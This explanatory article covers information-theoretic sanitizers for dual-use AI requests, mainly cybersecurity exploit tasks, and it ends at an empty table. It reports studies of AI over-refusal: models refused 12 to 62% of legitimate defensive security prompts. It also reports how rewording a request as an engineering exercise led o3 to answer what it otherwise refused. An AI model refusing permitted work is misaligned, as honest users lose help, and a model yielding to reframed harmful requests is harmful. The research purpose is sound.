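# Separating helpful from harmful information in dual-use AI requests

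## What would it mean to keep the helpful part of a request and drop the harmful part?

A dual-use request asks an AI system for an answer that can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Many such requests concern biology or computer security, where defending against an attack requires much of the same knowledge as carrying one out. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have mostly trained their models to refuse requests that look dangerous. Another proposal is to let the model answer but have a sanitizer change the request before it reaches the model. The sanitizer replaces the request with a representation that keeps the information needed for a helpful answer and drops the information needed for a harmful one. Mathematical tools from privacy research can be used to study whether such a representation exists and, if it doesn't, how much harmful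 information must come through with the helpful information.

A user might paste in some source code, name the product and version it comes from, and ask how this class of memory error works. An administrator who has to patch the product needs to know the type of flaw, its root cause and the component that contains it. A harmful answer would also have to include an input that reaches the faulty code, a way to control what the program does next, and details of the system under attack.

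*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) divides security work along similar lines. Each of the benchmark's 430 tasks has three phases: explaining a flaw, demonstrating it with a minimal input (a "proof of concept") and building a working exploit. One example is a 2016 flaw in the programming language PHP. The explanation can be little more than a statement that inadequate error handling could lead PHP to write outside its allotted memory. The proof of concept makes PHP crash under a memory-checking tool. A public exploit for the same flaw opens a remote shell, which lets an attacker run commands on the server.

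Proofs of concept are hard to classify because some only show that the faulty code is reachable, while others amount to most of an exploit. Three security experts therefore rated each one from 1 to 4, with a higher rating meaning that less work remains before it can do damage. To check the ratings, Saebo and colleagues asked two AI models for exploits, with and without a proof of concept to start from. At rating 3, the proof of concept raised the number of successes out of 24 from 14 to 17 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and from 11 to 18 for MiMo V2.6 Pro. At rating 4, successes out of 27 rose from 15 to 26 and from 21 to 26, respectively. Harm is therefore a matter of degree, and a designer who wants to drop the harmful part has to decide where it begins. The experts did not always agree on this. The benchmark draws the line between safe and risky between ratings 2 and 3, and pairs of expert ratings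 fell on the same side of that line in 82.4% of cases and matched exactly in 52.5%.

A sanitizer works on requests, so its success depends on which details of the request each kind of answer uses. Explaining a class of flaw takes little more than the name of the class, while an exploit depends on the version, the code and the attacker's goal. In the benchmark, the proof-of-concept and exploit tasks come with the same code and description of the flaw and differ only in the goal set by the prompt, so the removable part of a request can evidently be quite small.

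### A defence that changes the request

A refusal withholds the whole answer, so some honest users get no help. Five of the seven closed-weight models (those whose parameters the developer keeps private) in *CyberDualEval* refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in models from 2024. Its 2,390 prompts came from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every prompt was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of all the prompts and 30.5% of those with words such as "exploit" or "payload". They refused prompts that claimed authorization more often than the rest, and when the researchers removed the claim, the refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

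Wording can also lead a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) compared two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's model o3 fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. They propose training models on the safety of the answer instead of the user's apparent intent, a method OpenAI used in GPT-5. Each answer receives a safety score and a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product of the two, so an answer with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0 however helpful it is. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a benchmark of matched benign, dual-use and malicious prompts, is based on the same objection that a choice between complying and refusing is too coarse.

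With this kind of training, or with a filter that screens the finished answer, the model still receives the full request. Unlearning removes dangerous knowledge from the model for every user. A sanitizer alters the request and leaves the model's knowledge intact. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies of prompt security, classes such methods as input processing, which includes paraphrasing a prompt to disrupt an attack hidden in it. Rewriting also has practical drawbacks. *SecurityLingua* (2025) lists added delay, higher running costs and worse performance on the user's task.

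Here, a sanitizer is any rule, possibly randomized, that turns a request into a representation, such as a rewritten prompt or a vector of numbers, before the model answers. *PISanitizer* (2025) uses "sanitization" more narrowly, to mean removing an attacker's inserted instructions from a document before a model processes it. Those instructions aren't part of the user's task, so an ideal sanitizer could delete them without losing anything useful. In a dual-use request, however, the same sentence, or even the same word, may serve both the helpful answer and the harmful one.

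A sanitizer protects only to the extent that the harmful answer depends on details in the request. For example, a model that receives only "explain this class of memory error" can still use everything it learned about memory errors in training, but it can't tailor the answer to the version the user named.

### Measuring information in bits

Measuring how much of a detail remains requires a unit, and information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, uses the bit. The theory treats gaining information and losing uncertainty as the same thing. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) explains one bit as the information gained by ruling out half of the probability.

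Write U for the useful part of the request, i.e. what a helpful answer needs to know from it. The entropy of U is the average uncertainty about it:

H(U) = Σ p(u) log₂ (1/p(u)),

where the sum runs over the possible values u. Suppose that U is simply which of two classes of flaw the request concerns. If both are equally likely, H(U) is 1 bit. If one class accounts for nine requests in ten, H(U) is only about 0.47 bits, because a guess is usually right already.

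Conditional entropy, H(U|Z), is the average uncertainty about U that remains for someone who has the representation Z. Suppose the two classes are again equally likely, and Z identifies the class in half of all cases and is blank in the other half. No uncertainty remains when Z identifies the class, and one full bit remains when Z is blank, so H(U|Z) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½ bit.

Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before and after. Write S for the harmful part, i.e. what a harmful answer needs to know from the request. Then

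I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z).

This quantity is the leakage. *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (Witten, 2018) describes it as what a listener on a noisy telephone line learns about the speaker's message. For example, suppose the user has one of two equally likely versions of the product. Let S be the version, and let Z state it wrongly with probability q. The leakage is then 1 − h(q) bits, where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) works through the same noisy bit. The whole bit leaks when q = 0, half a bit leaks when q = 0.11, and nothing leaks when q = ½. The leakage is zero exactly when Z is statistically independent of S, because mutual information measures every kind of statistical dependence, not only the linear kind that the usual correlation coefficient measures.

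### The request, the representation and the leakage budget

The full model has one more variable, the request X, meaning everything that the sanitizer receives. Razeghi, Calmon and colleagues (2022), in *Bottlenecks CLUB*, give X, U and S a fixed joint distribution, which for present purposes describes the requests that reach a system and what each kind of answer needs from them. U and S may stand in X outright, as a version number does, or they may only correlate with it, as when the phrasing of a question hints at the user's skill. The sanitizer is a conditional distribution P(Z|X): for each possible request, it fixes the probability of each possible representation. Since the sanitizer has nothing but X to work from, the variables form a chain,

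(U, S) → X → Z,

which means that Z tells nothing further about U or S to someone who already has X.

What a sanitizer receives as input is partly a design choice. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (Wang, Basciftci and Ishwar, 2017) compares mechanisms that receive only the useful data with mechanisms that also receive the sensitive data. Access to both never worsens the achievable trade-off between privacy and utility, and in some cases strictly improves it. A sanitizer may therefore need to take in the harmful details of a request to remove them well.

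Now let A be the model's answer. The model computes A from Z, together with stored knowledge and random choices that have nothing to do with this particular request, so the chain continues from Z to A. The data processing inequality then states that

I(S;A) ≤ I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;X).

Nothing computed from Z can carry more information about S than Z does. The proof has two steps. First, Z and A together carry exactly as much information about S as Z alone, because A adds nothing about S once Z is known. Second, A alone carries at most as much as Z and A together, a property that Witten calls monotonicity of mutual information. If Z carries half a bit about the product version, no model, however strong, can extract more than half a bit about the version from Z. The same inequality holds for the useful part, I(U;A) ≤ I(U;Z), so no model can recover useful information from Z that the sanitizer removed.

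A related result covers secrets that nobody listed. If another fact, such as who owns the server, is related to the representation Z only through S, then Z leaks no more about that fact than it does about S. Wang and colleagues call this the linkage inequality. They show that mutual information satisfies it, but that differential privacy, a widely used standard for releasing statistics from databases, does not always.

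All of this assumes that Z is the model's only source of information about the request. Earlier messages in the conversation, or details of the user's account, would break the chain. *Utility-Privacy Tradeoff in Databases* (2011) allows for recipients who combine side information with the released data. For example, suppose a fair coin toss decides whether Z names the correct version or the other one. Z alone then leaks nothing about the version, but Z and the coin toss together reveal the version completely.

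With these pieces the question in the title becomes an optimization problem. For a leakage budget ε, choose the sanitizer P(Z|X) so as to

maximize I(U;Z) subject to I(S;Z) ≤ ε.

Razeghi and colleagues solve a variant that also caps I(X;Z), the total information that the representation retains. Two sanitizers are always available. One outputs a blank Z, which leaks nothing but is useless and amounts to refusing everyone. The other sets Z = X, which preserves all the useful information and leaks all the harmful information. The options between these extremes depend on how U and S are related. If the class of flaw and the product version are independent, Z can name the class and omit the version, which keeps one bit of useful information without leaking any harmful information.

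Suppose instead that each class of flaw goes with one of the versions in 89% of requests. Naming the class now leaks half a bit about the version, even though the version appears nowhere in Z. A sanitizer with a budget of ε = 0.1 could name the class for a randomly chosen fifth of requests and send a blank for the rest. This would stay within the budget and deliver 0.2 bits of the one bit that honest users need. One can also fix the amount of information to retain and minimize the leakage, a problem that *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues, 2014) named the privacy funnel.

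### What a proof covers

A sanitizer "provably" removes the harmful part, up to ε, if the bound holds against any reader of Z. The idea of such a reader comes from *Privacy Against Statistical Inference* (du Pin Calmon and Fawaz, 2012), which assumes an adversary that is "passive but computationally unbounded". The adversary knows the joint distribution of the data and exactly how the release mechanism works. It assigns a probability to each possible value of S and receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true value. The lowest average penalty is H(S) without Z and H(S|Z) with it, and the difference is the leakage. A bound on leakage therefore limits how much even the best possible reader can gain from Z, including a reader using methods not yet invented, and it holds even if the sanitizer's design is public.

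A test against known attacks supports only the much narrower claim that the sanitizer withstood those attacks in that configuration. Another attack may still recover S from the same Z. Hong and colleagues ran 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models, using 100 harmful queries and three automated judges. The measured success of an attack varied with the target model, the assistant model that helped write the attack, and even the description of the harmful behaviour given to the judge. Some attacks scored low because the target model could not carry out the disguised task, which is little evidence that the model is safe.

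However, the information-theoretic approach behind the proof requires statistical knowledge of the data, as Razeghi and colleagues acknowledge. For a census table, one can estimate the joint distribution of the attributes by counting. For free-text requests, somebody first has to decide what S is, and the experts who rated proofs of concept for *CyberDualEval* disagreed about a closely related question. If the assumed distribution is wrong, the number the theorem yields for the deployed system may also be wrong, even though the theorem still holds.

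The mathematics comes from research on releasing personal data without revealing private attributes. For instance, a customer might want to share film ratings with a recommendation service without disclosing an age group or income that correlates with them. Older work on secret communication assumed a third-party eavesdropper who should receive nothing. In the setting of Makhdoumi and colleagues, the legitimate recipient of the data is also the possible adversary, so the sender cannot simply cut the recipient off. The framework therefore suits dual-use requests, where the same representation has to support a helpful answer while hindering a harmful one. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) have since applied information leakage to the misuse of language models. They set bounds on what a model's answers reveal and proved that such bounds make the model less useful.

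The privacy setting is an imperfect match for AI misuse. In the privacy setting, the person who supplies X wants to protect S from a recipient who is under suspicion. A misuser of an AI system writes X himself and already has S. The model reads Z, so low leakage prevents it from tailoring its answer to S for him, but he can still take a general answer and work out the rest himself. He can also choose his wording with the sanitizer in mind, and if enough misusers do so, the distribution of requests is no longer the one for which the proof was valid.

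## How much must leak if the helpful part is kept?

The least possible leakage depends on how much information the sanitizer has to keep. In the privacy funnel of Makhdoumi and colleagues, the sanitizer must retain at least t bits about the request, and the least possible leakage is

G(t) = min I(S;Z) over all P(Z|X) with I(X;Z) ≥ t.

This curve runs from the blank representation, where G(0) = 0, to the unchanged request, where G(H(X)) = I(X;S).

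The requirement I(X;Z) ≥ t comes from the same prediction task as the leakage, except that the recipient predicts the whole request X instead of S. Capping the average logarithmic penalty at D bits is equivalent to setting t = H(X) − D. Retained information and leakage are therefore both measured in bits, so a designer can ask how many bits of retained information must be given up to reduce leakage by one bit.

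### Searching for the best sanitizer

A minimization problem is convex if the average of any two permitted solutions is also permitted, and the quantity being minimized is no higher at that average than it is on average at the two solutions. An algorithm that keeps making small improvements to a convex problem ends up at the best solution. In the funnel, leakage meets the second condition, but the set of permitted rules does not meet the first. Suppose that X is a single fair bit and t = 1. The rule Z = X keeps the whole bit, and so does Z = 1 − X, since anyone who knows the rule can undo it. Their average reports the true bit half of the time and the opposite bit otherwise, so Z contains no information about X and the rule is not permitted. A search by small improvements can therefore get stuck at one rule while a quite different rule leaks less.

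Makhdoumi and colleagues proposed a greedy algorithm, which takes the best available step each time without looking ahead. It starts from Z = X, so every possible request has its own representation. At each step, it computes the effect of merging each pair of representations, rules out merges that would push I(X;Z) below t, and carries out the remaining merge that reduces leakage most. It stops when no permitted merge is left. For example, requests that differ only in the product version might end up with the same representation, so the model could no longer determine which version the user has. Each step takes little computation because a merge changes only the terms of I(S;Z) and I(X;Z) that involve the two merged values.

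The algorithm is only locally optimal, because it can't undo a merge and an early merge may rule out a better grouping later. It also never randomizes. In the earlier case, where the class of flaw matches the product version in 89% of requests, suppose X is the class alone and t = 0.2. Merging the two classes would leave 0 bits, which is less than t, so the algorithm stops at once with Z = X and leaks half a bit. Naming the class in a random fifth of requests would keep the required 0.2 bits and leak only 0.1.

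Makhdoumi and colleagues tried the algorithm on US census data from 1994. The data to release were age group, gender and education level, and the private data were age group and whether a person earned more than $50,000. They also ran a modified version that searches for the largest leakage at each level of retained information. The gap between the two results indicates how much more a careless design can leak while retaining the same number of bits. The real gap may be wider, because neither search is guaranteed to find the true extreme.

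Zarrabian and Sadeghi (2024) point out in *An Algorithm for Enhancing Privacy-Utility Tradeoff in the Privacy Funnel* that merging can lose more useful information than necessary. An alternative uses the lift, the factor by which seeing a representation z changes the probability of a harmful detail s. If the designer caps the lift for every pair of s and z, a linear program can find the best rule exactly. But leakage is an average of the logarithm of the lift, so capping every value is stricter than the budget requires. Zarrabian and Sadeghi instead cap the average for each z and search for rules that come close to the cap. On 100 generated distributions with four values of S and seven of X, this kept more information than the earlier methods at the same budget. Their method is a heuristic and is not guaranteed to find the optimum.

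A fast method that always finds the optimum probably doesn't exist. *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (Bruno and Vaccaro, 2026) proves that no algorithm can compute the funnel in polynomial time for every distribution unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a network contains k points that are all linked to one another. It converts the network into a joint distribution of X and S for which the least leakage falls below a certain threshold exactly when such a group exists. The same limit applies to approximations whose error must shrink in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of possible requests. These are worst-case results about distributions built for the proof. A designer with a short list of request types may still find the best sanitizer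 by computer.

### The information bottleneck in reverse

The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999, uses the same two quantities with their roles exchanged. With S as the target, it is the problem

min I(X;Z) over all P(Z|X) with I(S;Z) ≥ C.

The bottleneck keeps information about S and discards as much else as possible, while the funnel keeps information about X and discards as much as possible about S. The standard bottleneck algorithm looks for a rule at which I(X;Z) − β·I(S;Z) stops changing, where β sets the weight of the target. That rule may be a minimum, which addresses the bottleneck, or a maximum, which addresses the funnel. Makhdoumi and colleagues wrote their own algorithm because the standard one isn't guaranteed to reach either.

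The solutions differ even when X is a single bit. Let X be a fair bit that agrees with S in 89% of requests, and suppose that Z must keep half a bit of information about X. In the bottleneck solution that Zaidi and colleagues give for this case, Z is X with random errors in 11% of requests. This Z carries about 0.29 bits about S, the most possible for any representation that keeps half a bit about X. A sanitizer that passes X on in half of the requests and sends a blank in the rest also keeps half a bit about X, but it carries only 0.25 bits about S.

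Prompt defences built on the bottleneck take the useful part U as the target and compress the request as far as they can. Compression limits leakage because the leakage I(S;Z) can never exceed I(X;Z). But I(U;Z) can't exceed I(X;Z) either, so this limit on leakage is never lower than the amount of useful information kept.

### Bounds on the funnel

Even where nobody can compute G(t), two simple formulas confine it. For every t between 0 and H(X), Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, proved that

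max(0, t − H(X|S)) ≤ G(t) ≤ t · I(X;S)/H(X).

For the lower bound, take any sanitizer that retains at least t bits about X.

1. I(X;Z) = I(S,X;Z). The sanitizer computes Z from X, so S adds nothing about Z for someone who already has X.
2. I(S,X;Z) = I(S;Z) + I(X;Z|S). This is the chain rule: the information that Z carries about the pair is what it carries about S, plus what it carries about X for someone who already knows S.
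3. I(X;Z|S) = H(X|S) − H(X|S,Z) ≤ H(X|S), because entropy is never negative.
4. Therefore I(S;Z) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|S) ≥ t − H(X|S).

The formula includes a 0 because leakage can't be negative. H(X|S) measures how much of the request's content the harmful part doesn't determine. A representation can hold up to that many bits before the bound requires any leakage. Every further bit must come from the harmful part. As Bruno and Vaccaro note, step 3 is an equality exactly when S and Z together identify the request.

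The upper bound comes from a simple sanitizer that passes the request on unchanged with probability t/H(X) and otherwise sends a blank. It retains t bits and leaks a fraction t/H(X) of I(X;S), so the best sanitizer leaks at most that much.

Suppose a request X contains 10 bits and I(X;S) = 2, so H(X|S) = 8. A sanitizer that has to keep 9 bits must leak at least 1 bit and need not leak more than 1.8. If it has to keep only 5, the bounds are 0 and 1. Where the minimum leakage falls between the bounds depends on the joint distribution of X and S, and Calmon and colleagues give an extreme case for each bound.

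In one of them, X = (S, W), where W is independent of S. The request consists of the harmful part and something unrelated to it, as when a user names a product version and also asks for the reply in French. Setting Z = W keeps H(W) = H(X|S) bits and leaks nothing. To keep more, the sanitizer can send W alone in some requests and the pair (S, W) in the others. It then leaks exactly t − H(X|S), which matches the lower bound for every t.

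In the other case, X is a function of S, so the harmful part determines the whole request. Someone who knows S has nothing left to learn about X, so I(X;Z|S) = 0 and every sanitizer leaks exactly as much as it retains. The leakage is t, which is both the upper bound, since I(X;S) = H(X), and the lower bound, since H(X|S) = 0. A sanitizer can reduce leakage for these requests only by passing on less information.

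Calmon and colleagues also proved that G(t) is a convex curve and that the ratio G(t)/t never falls as t grows. The first bits that a sanitizer passes on therefore add the least leakage, and each further bit adds at least as much as the one before. The curve can be convex even though, as found earlier, the search for a sanitizer is not a convex problem. Averaging the rules Z = X and Z = 1 − X destroyed the information only because the recipient couldn't tell which rule had produced Z. If Z also includes the name of the rule, the retained information and the leakage are each the average of the two rules' values.

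### Counting only the useful part

The classical funnel treats every bit about X as worth keeping. That suits a person who wants to release as much of a data record as possible, but a request to an AI system also contains greetings, irrelevant background and details that only a misuser needs. Here the quantity to preserve is I(U;Z), and the bound has to change accordingly. Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund (2022), in *Bounds for Privacy-Utility Trade-off with Non-zero Leakage*, derived the version with a separate useful variable:

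I(U;Z) ≤ I(S;Z) + H(U|S).

The proof takes three steps.

1. I(U;Z) ≤ I(S,U;Z), because Z carries at least as much information about a pair as about one of its members.
2. I(S,U;Z) = I(S;Z) + I(U;Z|S), by the chain rule.
3. I(U;Z|S) ≤ H(U|S), because Z can't remove more uncertainty about U than there is.

Now suppose that a reader of Z can recover U without error. Then I(U;Z) = H(U), and the inequality becomes

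I(S;Z) ≥ H(U) − H(U|S) = I(U;S).

A sanitizer whose output Z delivers the whole useful part U must leak at least I(U;S), the information that U shares with the harmful part S. If the request determines U, setting Z = U achieves this minimum. A sanitizer can leak less only by leaving honest users with some uncertainty about U. Because I(S;Z) ≥ I(U;S) − H(U|Z), each bit by which the leakage falls below I(U;S) leaves them with at least one bit of uncertainty.

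The proof makes no assumption about how Z was produced, so the same ceiling applies whether the sanitizer has access to only the useful data or to the private data as well. Zamani and colleagues consider both cases.

How close a particular sanitizer gets to the ceiling follows from an exact version of the formula:

I(U;Z) = I(S;Z) + H(U|S) − H(U|S,Z) − I(S;Z|U).

The two subtracted terms are the losses. H(U|S,Z) is the uncertainty that remains about the useful part for someone who has both the harmful part and the representation. I(S;Z|U) is the harmful information that Z carries beyond what U already reveals, so this leakage adds no useful information. In the example of the two classes of flaw, a budget of 0.1 bits gives a ceiling of 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 useful bits, but the sanitizer that names the class in a fifth of requests delivers only 0.2. The missing 0.4 bits all come from H(U|S,Z), because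 in the four-fifths of requests with a blank, someone who knows the version still has half a bit of uncertainty about the class.

In some cases, a sanitizer can reach the ceiling exactly. One is where U determines S, for instance if a helpful answer needs the precise build number of a product and a harmful one needs only the major version. Zamani and colleagues proved that the best sanitizer with a leakage budget of ε, below I(U;S), then keeps H(U|S) + ε useful bits. For a sanitizer that sees both parts, they also proved a general guarantee. With α = ε/H(S), its shortfall from the ceiling need not exceed

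α·H(S|U) + (1 − α)·(log₂(I(U;S) + 1) + 4) bits.

If the two parts share 15 bits and the budget is close to zero, this comes to about 8 bits. That is a small loss if the useful part has 200 bits that the harmful part doesn't determine, as a long piece of source code might. The guarantee is useless for examples with only a handful of bits. Only certain distributions allow the ceiling to be reached with no leakage, and *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations* (Coban, Shkel and Telatar, 2026) proves that recognizing these distributions is NP-complete.

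### An example with three bits

Let a, b and c be independent fair bits, and let X = (a, b, c), U = (a, b) and S = (b, c). In the administrator's request, a could stand for which of two tools the administrator uses to install patches, b for which of two components contains the flaw, and c for which of two operating systems the server runs. Repairing the flaw requires knowing a and b, and attacking the server requires knowing b and c.

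Someone who knows S still lacks a, so H(U|S) = 1. U and S share b, so I(U;S) = 1. The ceiling is therefore I(U;Z) ≤ 1 + I(S;Z).

| Representation Z | Useful bits, I(U;Z) | Leaked bits, I(S;Z) | All retained bits, I(X;Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| blank | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a, and b in half of requests | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| a and b | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| a and c | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| a, b and c | 2 | 2 | 3 |

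With zero leakage, a sanitizer can keep at most one of the two useful bits, and sending only a achieves this. Keeping both useful bits leaks one bit. To reach the points in between, the sanitizer always sends a, then sends b with probability ε and otherwise replaces it with a blank. The choice doesn't depend on the content of the request, so the representation keeps 1 + ε useful bits and leaks ε bits. These points lie on the ceiling, so no other sanitizer can keep more useful information for the same leakage. Honest users lose nothing when the sanitizer drops c, whatever the leakage budget.

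Disguising b doesn't help either. The sanitizer could send a single bit indicating whether a and b are equal. On its own, this bit leaks nothing about S and counts as one useful bit, like a. But the model needs both a and b to repair the flaw, so any representation that lets it do so also reveals b.

The table also shows what goes wrong if a designer optimizes the wrong quantity. If the classical funnel must retain 2 bits, "a and b" and "a and c" are equally good solutions because both leak one bit, although "a and c" is missing half of what the administrator needs. The bottleneck with U as its target does not account for leakage. If it may retain only one bit, sending a and sending b are equally good because each delivers one useful bit, but a leaks nothing and b leaks a full bit. A sanitizer for dual-use requests therefore needs U and S in the same objective.

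### The same limit in error rates

A developer can't tell from a loss of half a bit how often answers will go wrong. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019) proved a related limit on error rates in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*. They assume that U and S are yes-or-no variables, that the sanitizer is a deterministic function of the request, and that a predictor guesses U from Z alone. Err₀ and Err₁ are the predictor's error rates among requests with S = 0 and S = 1.

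An adversary tries to guess S from the same Z and may use any classifier. The adversary's advantage, Adv, is the largest difference any classifier can achieve between how often it guesses 1 when S = 1 and how often it guesses 1 when S = 0. Adv is 0 if Z is independent of S and 1 if S can be determined exactly from Z.

The bound also depends on how much the useful part differs between the two groups of requests. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, D, between the distribution of U when S = 0 and its distribution when S = 1. It equals the number of bits that U would carry about S if both values of S were equally common. If Adv ≤ D, then

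Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ ½ (√D − √Adv)².

The proof works because √D behaves like a distance, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The direct route runs between the true distributions of U in the two groups, and the detour passes through the distributions of the predictor's outputs in each group. The first and last stretches of the detour are at most √Err₀ and √Err₁ long. The middle stretch is at most √Adv, because the predictor's only input is Z, so its outputs can't differ between the groups by more than Z does. If the true distributions are further apart than √Adv, then √Err₀ and √Err₁ must add up to at least the remaining distance.

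For the two classes of flaw and the two product versions, D = 0.5, because one class accounts for 11% of the requests about one version and 89% of those about the other. If the sanitizer hides the version completely, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.25.

A more direct argument gives a much higher figure in this example. A predictor that can't distinguish the versions must predict a given class equally often for both. Within each group, the error rate is at least the gap between how often the class is predicted and how often it occurs, and these two gaps add up to at least 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78. If both versions are equally common, the predictor is wrong at least 39% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The general form is Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ Δ − Adv, where Δ is the difference between the two groups in how often U = 1. It also holds for randomized sanitizers and is at least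 as strong as the bound of Zhao and colleagues wherever theirs applies, so their result is a correct but cautious estimate of the damage.

If U has the same distribution in both groups, D and Δ are both 0, so neither bound rules anything out. This agrees with the limit in bits, since I(U;S) is also 0.

The two kinds of limit diverge when the harmful attribute is rare. Zhao and colleagues point out that their bounds depend only on what happens within each group, not on the groups' sizes, whereas mutual information shrinks towards zero as one group becomes rare. If S = 1 in one request out of a thousand, H(S) is about 0.011 bits, and no representation can leak more than that. A leakage budget of 0.02 bits would then permit a sanitizer that reveals S every time, so a developer needs to check H(S) before setting a budget in bits.

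Zhao and colleagues also compared nine methods on census records and more than 20,000 face images. On the census records, the useful task was to predict income, and the adversary tried to infer gender, age or education. No method hid the sensitive attribute well while losing little accuracy on the useful task. Methods based on differential privacy added either so much noise that useful and sensitive information both disappeared, or so little that both survived. The best compromises came from adversarial training, in which the sanitizer learns by competing with a simulated adversary.

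Such experiments can't establish that the loss was unavoidable, because another method might have done better on both counts. To find out, we need to know which combinations are possible. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao and Dan, 2020) describes the region of accuracy and independence from a protected attribute that representations of given data can reach. A better design could improve a sanitizer that falls short of the region's boundary, but on the boundary, hiding more of the attribute reduces accuracy.

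## When can the two parts be separated completely?

Privacy researchers call zero leakage perfect privacy. With no leakage allowed, the ceiling from the previous section becomes I(U;Z) ≤ H(U|S), so a sanitizer can keep at most the part of U that S doesn't determine. But sometimes every representation with zero leakage is useless even though H(U|S) is large. How much a sanitizer can keep depends on the joint distribution of U, S and X, and on whether the sanitizer can see the harmful part.

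### Changes that leave the harmful part alone

The first question is whether a sanitizer can reveal anything about the request X, useful or not. Suppose requests come in three kinds, and S is whether the user has the older or the newer version of a product. The user has the newer version in 20% of requests of the first kind, 50% of the second and 80% of the third. Half of all requests are of the second kind, and a quarter are of each of the other two.

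Naming the request's kind would leak information about the version, but the sanitizer can safely report whether the request is of the second kind or one of the other two. The chance of the newer version is 50% either way, because the 20% and 80% chances for the other two kinds average to 50%. The model therefore receives one of the 1.5 bits in X and no information about S.

The general condition comes from the matrix P(S|X), which has a row for each value of S and a column for each possible request. Each column contains the probabilities of the values of S given that request. A reader who sees Z = z changes the probability of each request from p(x) to p(x|z). The reader's new probabilities for S are an average of the columns, weighted by p(x|z). Leakage is zero exactly when this average is the same for every z, or

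P(S|X) · (p(·|z) − p) = 0 for every z.

The vectors that a matrix turns into zero form its null space. If the null space contains only the zero vector, then p(x|z) = p(x) for every z, and Z carries no information about the request. Rassouli and Gündüz (2017) show in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* that any nonzero null vector makes an informative release possible. Its entries add up to zero, so adding a small multiple of it to p gives another valid distribution over requests with the same probabilities for S. In the example, (1, −2, 1) is a null vector, so moving probability from the second kind of request to the other two in equal amounts doesn't change how common each version is.

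A matrix with more columns than rows always has a non-trivial null space, so a non-zero null vector exists whenever there are more requests than values of S. Otherwise, one exists only if the matrix's columns happen to be linearly dependent.

Zero leakage doesn't depend on how common each harmful detail is. The probability of Z = z given S = s is the sum of P(z|x)·P(x|s) over all requests x, which doesn't include the overall frequency of s. If the newer version becomes more popular, the sanitizer still leaks nothing, as long as users of each version word their requests as before.

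### The smallest principal inertia component

Calmon and colleagues express the same condition through features of the request. A feature f assigns a number to each request, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. If the average of f differs between groups of requests with different values of S, f carries information about the harmful part. The mean of the squares of these group averages is the share of f's variance that S explains.

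The principal inertia components are the values of this share for a particular sequence of features. The first feature is the one that S explains best, and each later feature is the one that S explains best among those uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. The smallest component belongs to the feature that S explains least. Calmon and colleagues proved that a sanitizer can release some information about X at zero leakage if and only if the smallest component is zero. For this condition, they set the smallest component to zero whenever there are more possible requests than values of S.

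The proof constructs a representation with only two values. It starts with a feature f whose average is zero for every value of S. For a request x, the sanitizer sends Z = 2 with probability ½ + εf(x) and Z = 1 otherwise. Choosing ε = 1/(2 max|f|) keeps these probabilities between 0 and 1. Then

P(Z = 2 | S = s) = ½ + ε·E[f(X) | S = s] = ½

for every s, so Z is independent of S. It still carries information about X because f isn't the same for every request. In the three-kind example, f = (1, −1, 1) and ε = ½. The sanitizer then sends 1 for the second kind of request and 2 for the others, which is the representation found earlier.

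This construction can retain at most one bit because Z has only two values. Calmon and colleagues note that the amount it is guaranteed to retain may be far below the best possible when there are many requests, and that this amount shrinks towards zero if some request is very rare.

If the smallest component is positive, a sanitizer can't retain any information without leaking some. The lowest possible ratio of leakage to retained information is then also positive, and it is never higher than the smallest component. For the two classes of flaw that each go with one product version in 89% of requests, the smallest component is 0.78² ≈ 0.61 and the lowest ratio is 0.5. The sanitizer that names the class in a fifth of requests leaks 0.1 bits to retain 0.2, so no sanitizer that sees only the class can retain that amount and leak less.

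### Computing the best release

The privacy funnel is hard to compute in general, but at zero leakage it becomes a linear program, which fast exact methods can solve. Rassouli and Gündüz solve it in two stages, for the case where all information about X counts as useful.

1. List the extreme distributions over requests that give S its usual probabilities. A distribution is extreme if it isn't a mixture of two others that also meet this requirement.
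2. Choose how often Z should point to each of these distributions, so that together they reproduce the true frequencies of requests and leave as little uncertainty about X as possible.

Only extreme distributions matter because entropy is concave. Replacing a mixture with its parts and telling the reader which part applies never increases the average uncertainty.

Their numerical example has a private variable, S, with two values and data with four. If the data are four kinds of request, their frequencies are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, and the chance that S = 1 is 30%, 80%, 50% and 40%, respectively. Across all requests, the chance is 46.25%. Four of the six pairs of kinds can be mixed to give exactly this figure, and the best solution uses three of those four pairs.

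| Value of Z | How often it occurs | What the request may be |
|---|---|---|
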